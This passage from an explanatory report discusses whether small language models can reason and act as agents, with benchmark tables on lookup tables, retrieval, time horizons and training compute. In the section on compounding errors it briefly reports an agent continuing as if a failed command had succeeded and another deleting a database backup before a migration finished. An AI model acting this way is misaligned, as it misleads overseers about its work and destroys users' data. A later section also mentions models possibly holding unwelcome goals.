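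They then trained larger models on 262 billion tokens. All three models below use 3.8 billion parameters per token. The first two have the same total size, but the second has fewer experts and a table with 5.7 billion parameters. The third has a table with 18.5 billion.

| Test | What it covers | No table, 26.7 billion | Table, 26.7 billion | Larger table, 39.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Recall of facts | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
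| TriviaQA | Recall of facts | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions | 58.0 | 62.7 | 63.3 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

Cheng and colleagues expected the table to help mainly with knowledge, but at equal size it added 5.0 points on BBH and only 3.0 on MMLU (their abstract gives 3.4). The contrast depends on which tests are compared, since the gain on C-Eval was almost as large as on BBH, and the gain on mathematics was smaller than on MMLU. The two tests of plain recall showed the smallest gains, which is the clearest surprise.

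That result makes sense if a network's capacity for facts depends on its total number of parameters, because moving 5.7 billion parameters from experts to a table doesn't change the total. The model with the larger table had more parameters, and it gained another 1.8 points on PopQA and 1.1 on TriviaQA, while its programming score fell. Cheng and colleagues think this model needed longer training to make full use of its table.

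The researchers attribute the gains in reasoning to the layers that the table frees up. At the end of a name, the state of the Engram model after layer 5 most closely resembled that of the ordinary model after about layer 12. The later layers could then work on the rest of the problem. The effect may be smaller elsewhere in a text, because a table of phrases should help most with names. The table also seems to free attention for distant parts of the text. When the models had to find several items hidden in a long document, accuracy rose from 84% to 97% with the table.

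If this explanation is right, storing phrases separately saves room and also improves reasoning, because the same layers no longer have to do both jobs. That supports Karpathy's complaint that much of the work current models do is memory. But the model still has all of its knowledge, stored in a different place, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could reason equally well without it.

Cheng and colleagues also switched the table off in a finished model. Scores on factual tests fell to between 29% and 44% of their original level, while reading comprehension scores fell only to between 81% and 93%. Part of the drop may come from suddenly removing a component the network had learned to rely on. If the network can no longer recognise the name in a question, it may also fail to retrieve facts stored outside the table. Because of such side effects, Cheng and colleagues concentrated on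 these two kinds of test, so the experiment doesn't establish how well the network reasons without the table.

The table can also be stored outside the AI chip. Row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can work out in advance which rows it will need and fetch them from ordinary memory while the first layer is running. When Cheng and colleagues attached a table with 100 billion parameters to dense models with 4 and 8 billion, the models produced text 1.9% and 2.8% more slowly, respectively. The experiment measured only speed, not whether models this small could make good use of a table that large.

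DeepSeek (2026) released DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model with an Engram table, on 10 September 2026. The model uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, the table adds 196 billion parameters to the 552 billion in the rest of the network. The developers' technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes lookups at two points in the network, each for sequences of two, three and four tokens, with eight tables for each length. These 48 tables each have about 16 million rows of 256 numbers, or about 197 billion numbers in total. Together they hold about 27% of the spare parameters, slightly more than the share that worked best in the small experiments. The model differs from its predecessor in several other ways, so its test scores don't show how much the Engram table contributes.

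### Searching for documents

A model can also get facts from text it never saw in training. In *retrieval*, a search system finds documents related to the task and adds them to the model's input. Developers can update the documents without retraining the model, and the documents can hold far more information than the model's weights can.

It is hard to tell how well retrieval replaces memory, because models have often memorised the answers already. The questions in MuSiQue, a test from 2021, were meant to be impossible for models to answer without the source text, but Llama 3.3 70B scores more than 26 out of 100 without it.

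*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) separates memorised knowledge from reasoning by replacing real names with invented ones. It uses a language model to turn 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata into 6,290 linked pages, similar to a small encyclopedia. The pages come in two versions with the same sentences and links. One version uses real names. In the other, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. A model can reason about both versions in the same way, but its memorised facts help only in the one with real names. The difference between its scores on the two versions is its *knowledge advantage*.

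In the first of two tasks, models answer 1,200 questions that each combine two to four facts. One question asks who Ryan Reynolds's birthplace was named after. To answer it, a model needs the facts that Reynolds was born in Vancouver and that the city was named after the explorer George Vancouver. Gu and colleagues tested six models and scored answers from 0 to 100 by how well their words matched the correct answer.

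Without documents, the models scored about 20 in the real world and almost 0 in the renamed one, a knowledge advantage of about 20 points. A single search before answering raised scores in both worlds, but more in the real one, so the advantage grew by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models could alternate between reasoning and searching, the advantage was 5.2 and 10.3 points smaller, respectively, than without documents.

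Finally, Gu and colleagues gave the models ten documents that always included the right ones. The gap then disappeared, and some models did even better in the renamed world. The models could therefore reason just as well about unfamiliar people and places once they had the right text. The difficulty was in finding that text, because the search system, which itself relied on a language model, found fewer of the right documents in the renamed world. Better search tools might close much of the remaining gap without any change to the model.

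The results of the second task were less encouraging. A model has to get from one page to another by clicking links, such as from Geoffrey Hinton to Ryan Reynolds. It has at most 30 steps, and the shortest route usually takes about five. When models could see only the links, GPT-5-mini and the two Kimi K2 models reached the target about 30 percentage points more often in the real world. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and two open OpenAI models, the gap was about 20 points. Gu and colleagues think the first group makes better use of what it has memorised, so a smaller gap isn't necessarily a strength.

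Letting the models read each page narrowed the gap by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini and 7.0 for Gemini, but most of it remained. Memorised facts give the models shortcuts. For example, one model looking for a page about the Brussels area reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and so probably links to pages about Brussels, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. GPT-5-mini brought in at least one outside name like this in 48% of its steps when it saw only the links, and in 35% when it could read the pages.

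In the question task, it is clear from the start what the model has to find out. In the navigation task, the model has to judge which of many links looks promising, and background knowledge helps with every choice. Much practical work is more like navigation. For example, someone fixing a program has to guess which of several hundred files to open first.

These results don't show how a model with little knowledge would perform. The renamed world hides only facts about particular people, places and organisations. The models still had general knowledge, such as what a university is and that hospitals employ doctors, and their reasoning ability came from training on text full of real facts.

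### Thinking as a way of remembering

Models don't always recall what they have stored. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning improves recall, even when a question needs only one fact. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with reasoning on or off. The parameters are the same either way, so any difference in recall comes from how well the model uses them.

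The researchers had each model answer 2,000 questions, mostly about single facts, up to 100 times each. They estimated the chance that at least one of a given number of attempts would be correct. Reasoning raised this chance for every model on both sets of questions, and almost doubled it in some cases for Qwen3-32B. The improvement was often larger with many attempts than with one, so reasoning seems to bring up facts that the model would otherwise almost never produce. Weaker models benefited more. Questions that needed several steps gained no more than simple ones, so breaking problems into parts can't be the main explanation.

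Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation alone. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Normal reasoning gave 27.9% and 56.9%. On the first set, more filler improved results up to about 2,000 tokens and worsened them beyond that.

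The facts that a model recalls while reasoning also help it answer. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name when it answered at once. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and named the right one. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts from its reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning off. The model again answered correctly. When given meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, recalled facts helped considerably more than meaningless text.

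This method of remembering can fail because the model may invent some of the facts it lists. On the harder set of questions, 41% of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26% when at least one was false. On the easier set, the figures were 71% and 32%. Part of the gap arises because hard questions lead to both more invented facts and more wrong answers. A smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

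These results make it harder to separate knowledge from reasoning by comparing immediate answers with considered ones, as Yang and colleagues did, because thinking can improve an answer by helping the model recall a stored fact. A model that reasons better can therefore appear to know more without having stored anything new, although reasoning can't recover a fact that was never stored.

The Nepal example also suggests a downside of removing knowledge. The names of nine other kings helped the model find the tenth, even though they look like trivia that a small model could do without. With a search engine, the model wouldn't have needed any of them.

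### How much does a reasoner need to know?

Critics of the cognitive core doubt that a model could lose most of its facts and still think well. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Goedecke notes that people learn methods of reasoning from particular cases and need a lot of practice before they can apply them generally. Goedecke suggests that the methods might depend on the remembered cases, so a model that lost the cases would lose the methods too.

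The best reply is that a network may need many examples to learn a method but not need to store them afterwards. In the OLMo experiment of Huang and colleagues, the model learned the order of 100 tokens from thousands of comparisons, and the order took far less room to store than the comparisons. Merullo and colleagues removed most of the memorised text they tested for, with little harm to logical reasoning. But both results concern tasks with clear rules. A doctor's or a lawyer's judgment may consist largely of comparisons with earlier cases, and nobody has shown that it can be stored in a much shorter form.

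Goedecke also argues that good reasoning may need broad concepts that don't fit into a small network. He cites research at Anthropic in which a question about dogs activated only a pattern for "dog" in a small model, while a large model also had patterns for more abstract ideas such as "animal" and "pet". This objection is harder to answer, because a search engine can supply a missing fact but not a missing concept. It is also consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that small networks fail to learn rarely useful features.

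Mowshowitz suggests that judgment depends on knowledge. He says a version of himself that was just as clever but knew far less would in effect be "kind of dumb", as young people can be. He expects knowledge to matter most for thinking that is original or draws on many subjects, and he doubts that a model with a billion parameters could hold a good conversation about anything at all.

Karpathy answers in his interview with Patel that knowledge also does harm. While working on nanochat, a small program for training chatbots, he wrote his own code to coordinate eight chips instead of using the standard tool. AI assistants kept misreading it because, as he explains in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM Cognitive Deficits*, they had "too much memory" of how people usually write such programs.

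Mowshowitz has noticed the same habit, but blames the models' inability to set aside an expectation when told it doesn't apply. On this view, the solution is better training rather than less knowledge. Gu and colleagues' results partly support both views. Given the right documents, some models did better with invented names than with real ones, apparently because what they remembered about the real names distracted them from the text. But this effect was small compared with how much memorised facts helped them in navigation.

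Karpathy accepts that the core needs some basic knowledge, and Mowshowitz accepts that for many tasks developers should look for the smallest store of knowledge that will do. They still disagree about how much knowledge the core needs and whether a single core could serve every task.

A model that relies on search also has to detect when it needs to search. According to *Does Reasoning Require Scale?*, developers have no reliable way to train small models to detect the limits of their competence, although the fall in guessing among Google's Gemini models suggests that training can help.

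A model that can recognise when it doesn't know the answer to a question may still not think to ask the question. In the calendar example, the documentation explains how the library treats a bare date, but a model would look that up only if it already suspected that time zones were involved in the missing day.

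## Does acting over many steps need a large model?

An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a search or a file edit. A surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses again. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, calls the surrounding program the harness.

An agent has to read results it couldn't have predicted and revise its plan, unlike a model answering an exam question. An early mistake may stay hidden until much later. A small model could therefore be good at each step and still rarely finish the job.

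### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes 100 steps only 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. The number of steps at which its chance falls to one-half is

H = ln(1/2) / ln(p)

H rises from 69 steps at 99% reliability to 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to show that a tiny gain on short tests can greatly increase how long a task an agent can finish. If larger models make slightly fewer mistakes per step, size could matter much more for agents than exam scores suggest.

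The formula assumes that a single mistake makes the whole task fail. In practice, an agent can often run a test, see that it failed and undo the change. If it catches and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. But an agent can recover only if it notices the mistake and can still undo it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each problem. One agent's command failed for lack of permission, and the agent carried on as if it had worked. Another agent deleted a database backup before it had finished moving the data.

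Sinha and colleagues tested whether size helps when a task requires neither knowledge nor planning. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number. On every turn, the model had to look up the number for one word and add it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without thinking first. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn, but the larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake by the end of turn 15. Extra parameters therefore made the models more reliable at a task that required no stored facts. Laber and colleagues found the same with long sums.

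Mistakes also led to more mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models did worse at turn 100, and the more wrong totals there were, the worse they did. This happened even to models with more than 200 billion parameters. Thinking removed the effect: Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were about as accurate after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one.

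Thinking also helped when the models had to add up the values of several words in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four words, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. The two models are the same size, so the improvement came from training and from extra computation during use. A real agent could use a calculator for the addition, and the experiment doesn't show how often such errors spoil practical work.

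Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 attempts by GPT-5 and Claude models at more realistic tasks, which involved websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As the tasks got longer, bad planning and forgotten instructions became the main causes of failure. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone won't solve the problem. Their evidence is indirect, because they didn't compare models of known sizes.

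### An agent with 3 billion active parameters

*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) presents Agents-A1, a June 2026 agent from a team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. It competes with models of a trillion parameters or more. The team started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an Alibaba mixture-of-experts model that has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token.

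Web pages usually give an answer without showing how somebody reached it, so the team collected about 100,000 records of work on research questions, programming, science and other tasks. Each record shows what the agent knew, did and got back at each step, and whether any automatic check succeeded. The records average 45,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. Stronger models produced many of them, including the searches of the live internet, and the team discarded searches that ended in wrong answers or obvious guesses.

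Agents-A1 first learned to imitate all the records together, which made it much better at searching but worse at some other things, such as following detailed instructions. The team thinks the tasks required conflicting habits, since searching takes many short turns, while following a complicated instruction takes one long stretch of reasoning.

To get around this, the team trained separate versions of the model as teachers for different domains. The search teacher trained on about 2,000 questions that it got right only some of the time, with a penalty for repeating searches. The tool-use teacher trained repeatedly on just 64 hard tasks. The team then combined the teachers' skills in a single student model. As the student attempted a task, the teacher for that domain assigned probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point, and training moved the student's probabilities toward the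 teacher's. This gave the student guidance in situations that its own mistakes had led to, which copying finished records could not do.

The table compares the result with the original Qwen model and three larger models. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of GPT-5.5, but the team groups it with the models above a trillion parameters.

| Test | Type of task | Original Qwen | Agents-A1 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
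|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0 | Web search | 41.4 | 56.4 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 42.3 |
| BrowseComp | Web search | 61.0 | 75.5 | 83.2 | 83.4 | 84.4 |
| GAIA | General assistance with tools | 59.8 | 96.0 | 80.6 | 98.1 | 87.4 |
| IFBench | Following detailed instructions | 70.2 | 80.6 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| FrontierScience-Research | Research-level science questions | 2.5 | 40.0 | 17.9 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
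| SciCode | Scientific programming | 37.1 | 44.3 | 53.5 | 50.0 | 56.1 |
| MLE-Bench-Lite | Machine-learning competitions | 24.2 | 43.9 | 62.1 | 63.6 | 72.7 |
| VitaBench | Simulated customer requests | 26.0 | 38.8 | 35.6 | 49.0 | 45.0 |

Agents-A1 beats all three larger models on SEAL-0, IFBench and FrontierScience-Research, but only SEAL-0 is good evidence that it is the better agent. IFBench tests single replies rather than actions. On FrontierScience-Research and two other science tests, Agents-A1 could use tools, such as a search engine, that the larger models could not. This probably favoured Agents-A1, although the team presents it as a demanding comparison for Agents-A1. The team says it withheld the tools because they can lower the scores of models that haven't learned to use them.

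The deficits in engineering are larger. SciCode supplies the scientific background for every problem, so a lack of scientific facts is unlikely to explain why Agents-A1 scores 9 points below Kimi K2.6.

MLE-Bench-Lite gives an agent a dataset and a task description from each of 22 past competitions, and 12 hours to build a model good enough for a medal. Agents-A1 won medals in 44% of cases, compared with 62% to 73% for the larger models. The team suggests that this work depends more on keeping a stable goal, remembering earlier decisions and not repeating failed experiments. Still, training raised the medal rate from 24% to 44% without adding parameters, which closed half the gap to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

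Agents-A1 can also keep working on a long task. In a competition to detect whale calls in recordings, it worked for 12 hours and reached gold-medal level. Its score rose from 0.58 to 0.99 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The team chose this example to show what the agent can do, so it may not be typical.

Combining several skills in one model weakened some of them. The science teacher scored 54.3 on FrontierScience-Research, while the final model scored 40.0. On VitaBench, the tool-use teacher scored 44.2 and the final model 38.8. The teachers and the final model are the same size. The method of combining them may be imperfect, or the skills may compete for the same parameters, as Huang and colleagues found in small networks. Either way, it seems easier to make a small agent very good at one type of work than at many.

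### Tool use in one family at several sizes

*Agentic Qwen* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two small agents trained at Alibaba for routine work with tools. AgenticQwen-8B is a dense model with 8 billion parameters. AgenticQwen-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

The agents practised mathematics, search and simulated office and customer-service tasks. A simple task might be to find a flight, book it and confirm the booking. After each round of reinforcement learning, a larger model, Qwen3-235B, added complications. The flight might be sold out, and the agent would have to look for a train.

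Simulated users also tried to mislead the agents. In one example, a coach asks the agent to nominate a basketball player for a state team and to add to the player's profile that he is the captain. The coach says the school has confirmed the player is eligible, but the records show that his grades are too low and that he is under a disciplinary hold. To succeed, the agent has to check the records and refuse the nomination, but still update the profile.

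The table gives average scores on seven sets of tool-use tasks, with all models answering without a separate thinking stage.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 52.0 |
| AgenticQwen-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 47.4 |
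| AgenticQwen-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 50.2 |

The largest ordinary Qwen3 model scored more than twice as high as the smallest, but the extra training closed 84% of that gap for the 8-billion-parameter model. The ordinary 30-billion-parameter model also matched the dense 32-billion-parameter one with about a tenth of the active parameters. Acting over many steps, like factual recall, may therefore benefit from inactive parameters, which add little to training compute. But one pair of models is weak evidence, and the two may also differ in their training.

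AgenticQwen was trained on tasks much like those in the tests. The same training might have improved Qwen3-235B too, so the results don't show that size no longer matters. The small agents also depended on the large model, which generated new tasks, simulated the users and tools, and graded the attempts. Their improvement slowed as they approached the large model's score.

The small models did less well at searching. On the web-browsing test WebWalker, AgenticQwen-30B-A3B scored 52.5 and Qwen3-235B scored 59.5. On GAIA, they scored 41.7 and 48.5. Lyu and colleagues partly blame the small models' input limit of about 40,000 tokens, which is too short for the documents that deep searches turn up. They say that open-ended tasks and very long inputs remain hard for small models, and that very large models may be necessary for difficult, specialised work such as writing whole programs.

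The number of parameters doesn't determine the limit on input length. Agents-A1 has slightly more parameters than AgenticQwen-30B-A3B, but its developers trained it on sequences of up to 131,000 tokens. It scored within about 9 points of GPT-5.5 on BrowseComp.

The harness and the test's software can matter as much as the model. In the research Chen and colleagues surveyed, a better harness repeatedly let the same model complete longer tasks. On τ²-bench, a customer-service test, Alibaba reports a score of 81.2 for the original Qwen model, but the Agents-A1 team measured only 32.5, perhaps because it used a different version of the test's code. That difference of nearly 50 points is larger than the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models in Alibaba's comparison. Much of the tool-use teacher's apparent rise from 32.5 to 82.5 may therefore come from learning the quirks of one setup.

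### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures agents by the difficulty of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Paid experts first attempt most of the tasks to establish how long they take, and METR fits a curve relating those times to the model's chance of success. Agents usually finish much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works alone for two hours. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security, and a program can check the results.

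GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its success seems to depend on whether it has the particular skills or knowledge that a task requires. If it failed through random slips, it would succeed some of the time at nearly every task.

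*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

There is much less evidence about small models. The open models that METR has measured include DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, all far larger than Agents-A1. A very large model doesn't necessarily have a long time horizon. Kimi K2 Thinking has a trillion parameters and was released three months after GPT-5, but its horizon was about an hour, less than half of GPT-5's.

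Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on a general index of ability since January 2026. If time horizons showed the same lag, the best open models would have a little under half the horizon of the best closed ones. But the best open models are large too, so this comparison is weak evidence of what an agent with 8 or 35 billion parameters could do.

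A small model could reach a time horizon of half an hour fairly easily and still be much further behind the frontier models than the ratio of their horizons suggests. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. The paper found that, for AI systems, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult than one that takes two minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily above 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

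The ability to keep a running tally may be related to time horizons. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked 205 models to count identical items, such as a row of the letter *a*. In half of the measurements, the model lost count at 50 items or fewer, and the best model got to 627. Turning reasoning on didn't change the median, perhaps because a note made halfway along doesn't help a model that can't find its place again. Models that count further tend to have longer time horizons, even after allowing for general ability. Larger models also tend to count further, but size doesn't fully explain the differences. Dai and Fan leave open whether agents need this ability.

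*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the time-horizon measurements and added tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Good judgment on open-ended work therefore seems hard for the largest models too, and a small agent's success on checkable tasks is not evidence that it has such judgment.

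### Persistence, competence and knowledge

An agent's score depends on at least three things: persistence, competence at individual steps (such as writing a correct function), and knowledge of the domain. Persistence means pursuing the goal without stopping early or violating its conditions. No study has varied these three separately in agents of different sizes, but the evidence suggests that they require different numbers of parameters.

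Persistence seems to depend least on model size. Thinking stopped small Qwen3 models from being thrown off by their own errors, while making models larger did not. The harness can also handle part of this. In machine-learning competitions, the Agents-A1 harness includes a notebook where the agent can write down failed strategies and reread them after the harness shortens the record of its earlier work.

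A model may also need very little training to become more persistent. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) describes records that each follow a chain of up to five related changes to real software projects, with an average of 116 tool uses per record. Training GLM-4.6, a large open model, on only 239 of these records raised its score on Toolathlon, a test of long tasks with tools, by 47%. GLM-4.6 had produced the records itself, so it must already have had most of the ability. A small model might have less ability for such training to bring out. Agents-A1 also still struggles to persist through dozens of experiments, and GPT-5 and Claude still forget instructions.

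A small model can learn to do the steps well in some kinds of work. For example, an 8-billion-parameter model can learn to handle bookings and customer records almost as well as an ordinary model 30 times its size, if its developers can simulate the work and check the results. Scientific programming and machine-learning engineering seem to need a larger model. Larger models also make fewer mistakes at a given level of training, and each mistake avoided matters a lot in a long task.

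Domain knowledge takes the most capacity to store, but retrieval can replace some of it, which probably helps explain why Agents-A1 does so well on questions it can answer by searching. Retrieval may help less in a machine-learning competition, where an experienced engineer knows which methods usually work on a given type of data and doesn't waste hours on the others. Some of what looks like poor competence or failure to follow a plan in a small agent may therefore be a lack of knowledge.

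In every test, a person or a program sets the goal and the score measures how well the agent achieves it, so none of these scores shows whether a model has goals of its own. Persistence here means carrying out an assigned task, and a model could be very good at that without wanting anything once the task is over. A model could also have unwelcome goals but be too incompetent to get far with them. The results for Agents-A1 and AgenticQwen show that small models can effectively pursue the goals they are given, whoever gives them.

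## How much training compute do facts and skills each take?

Developers often train small models on a great deal of text, so an agent with few parameters may still have taken a lot of compute to train. Comparing the compute needed for knowledge and for skill therefore means converting both to FLOP.

### The cost of a billion biographies

Facts are easier to convert, because the laboratory experiments supply nearly all the numbers. Suppose a developer wants a dense network to memorise F facts and nothing else. If each fact contains b bits and the network stores r bits per parameter, the number of parameters it needs is

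N = b × F / r

If each fact takes t tokens to state and needs E exposures, the number of training tokens is

D = F × t × E

Putting both into C = 6ND gives the training compute:

C = 6 × b × t × E × F² / r

*Physics of Language Models* trains networks on biographies of invented people. If each biography counts as one fact, a fact contains about 55 bits, and Allen-Zhu and Li's sample biography is about 70 tokens long. A network that sees each biography 1,000 times stores about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, learning a billion biographies would take 27.5 billion parameters, 70 trillion tokens and about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 30% of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

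Showing each biography only 100 times cuts the training compute to about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the original figure. The network then stores about 1 bit per parameter, so it needs 55 billion parameters, but it reads only 7 trillion tokens. A developer can't keep saving compute this way, though, because Lu and colleagues' networks reproduced almost nothing accurately with fewer than about 35 passes.

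These figures are illustrative and assume a dense network trained only on the biographies, with each one appearing equally often. They also assume a longer list of possible names, because the 160 million in the experiment are too few for a billion people. The number of training steps that Allen-Zhu and Li report implies about 85 tokens per biography in most of their larger runs, which would raise the compute estimates by about a fifth.

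Their most expensive run with 1,000 exposures covered 10 million people and took 8.5 days on 64 A100 chips. It used about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP by the formula. Covering a billion people, 100 times as many, would take 10,000 times as much compute, or more than 230 years on the same chips.

Compute grows with the square of the number of facts because more facts need both more text and a larger network, and the larger network has to process all of the text. Cutting compute therefore reduces the number of facts by a smaller factor. With a tenth of the compute, a developer could still store nearly a third as many facts, since √10 is about 3.2, and with a hundredth, a tenth as many.

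Something similar should hold for ordinary web text. If fact frequencies follow Zipf's law, doubling the text roughly doubles the number of facts that appear at least 100 times. The network also has to grow to store them all.

Dividing D by N gives the amount of text needed to fill each parameter. The number of facts cancels out:

D / N = t × E × r / b

This comes to about 2,500 tokens per parameter with 1,000 exposures and 130 with 100 exposures. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. By this arithmetic, even if it had trained only on biographies, it would have had too few exposures to store as much as its parameters can hold. Very large networks may need fewer exposures, since Huang and colleagues found that they retain rare examples better than small ones, but nobody has measured capacity at that size.

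### Storing the same facts for less

Developers can reduce this compute with a mixture-of-experts model, since inactive parameters don't add to N. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with 32 experts, the network had about 11.3 times as many total parameters as active ones and stored 1.3 times less knowledge per total parameter than a dense model. The compute needed for a given set of facts therefore falls by a factor of 11.3 / 1.3, or almost nine.

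Text quality matters even more. The table takes the capacities that Allen-Zhu and Li measured and applies them to a billion biographies. In the last two rows, seven of every eight tokens are junk, as in their experiment with poor text.

| Network and text | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts, 100 exposures | 83 billion | 7.3 billion | 7 trillion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
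| 32 experts, 1,000 exposures | 36 billion | 3.2 billion | 70 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Dense, 100 exposures | 55 billion | 55 billion | 7 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Dense, 1,000 exposures | 27.5 billion | 27.5 billion | 70 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Dense, mostly junk, useful text marked, 300 exposures | 55 billion | 55 billion | 168 trillion | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Dense, mostly junk, 1,000 exposures | 72 billion | 72 billion | 560 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |

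The highest compute estimate in the table is almost 800 times the lowest. All the estimates are extrapolated from small networks, so the exact figures mean little, but a gap that wide makes it hard to say how many facts a model can learn with a given amount of compute. The junk rows also overstate how much compute facts take in ordinary training, where the rest of the text teaches the model language and skills.

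Commercial models now have well over 32 experts. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reasoning model whose base has 962 billion parameters and uses 34.7 billion of them for each token. In the layers that have experts, each token uses 8 of 512. Microsoft AI trained the base on 33.55 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula. A dense model with 962 billion parameters would have taken about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the same text.

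The saving also grows with scale. Microsoft AI tested the design at several sizes. The smallest model had about 11 total parameters for every active one, and the largest had more than 28. Storage therefore grows faster than compute per token as this type of model gets larger.

Adding experts doesn't reduce the amount of text a model has to train on, however. Showing it each of Wikidata's 15 billion facts 100 times in 33.55 trillion tokens would require a fact every 22 tokens, leaving no room for other text. If inactive parameters add almost no compute, the compute needed to learn facts depends mainly on the amount of training text. It then grows in proportion to the number of facts rather than to its square, so a tenfold cut in compute would leave a tenth of the facts instead of a third. A model with experts would still know far more than a dense one trained with the same compute.

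Lookup tables such as Engram let a model store even more numbers relative to the arithmetic it does. Each token uses only about 12,300 of the 197 billion numbers in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's table. But nobody has measured how many bits of factual knowledge such a table can hold.

Inactive parameters do use other resources, such as memory and communication between chips. Microsoft AI compared its design, which has experts in every second layer, with one that has experts in every layer. The two needed nearly the same FLOP to reach a given quality, but Microsoft AI's design took 73% of the time. A limit expressed in FLOP would not reflect that difference.

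### Dividing a budget between parameters and text

The best way to divide training compute between parameters and text may depend on what the model has to learn. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the best split is the same for knowledge and for programming.

They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. They tested each model on 19 datasets of knowledge questions and programming tasks, and measured how much probability it gave to the correct answers. At each budget, they looked for the model size that did best on each dataset. They used some of the datasets to form their hypotheses and the rest to check them.

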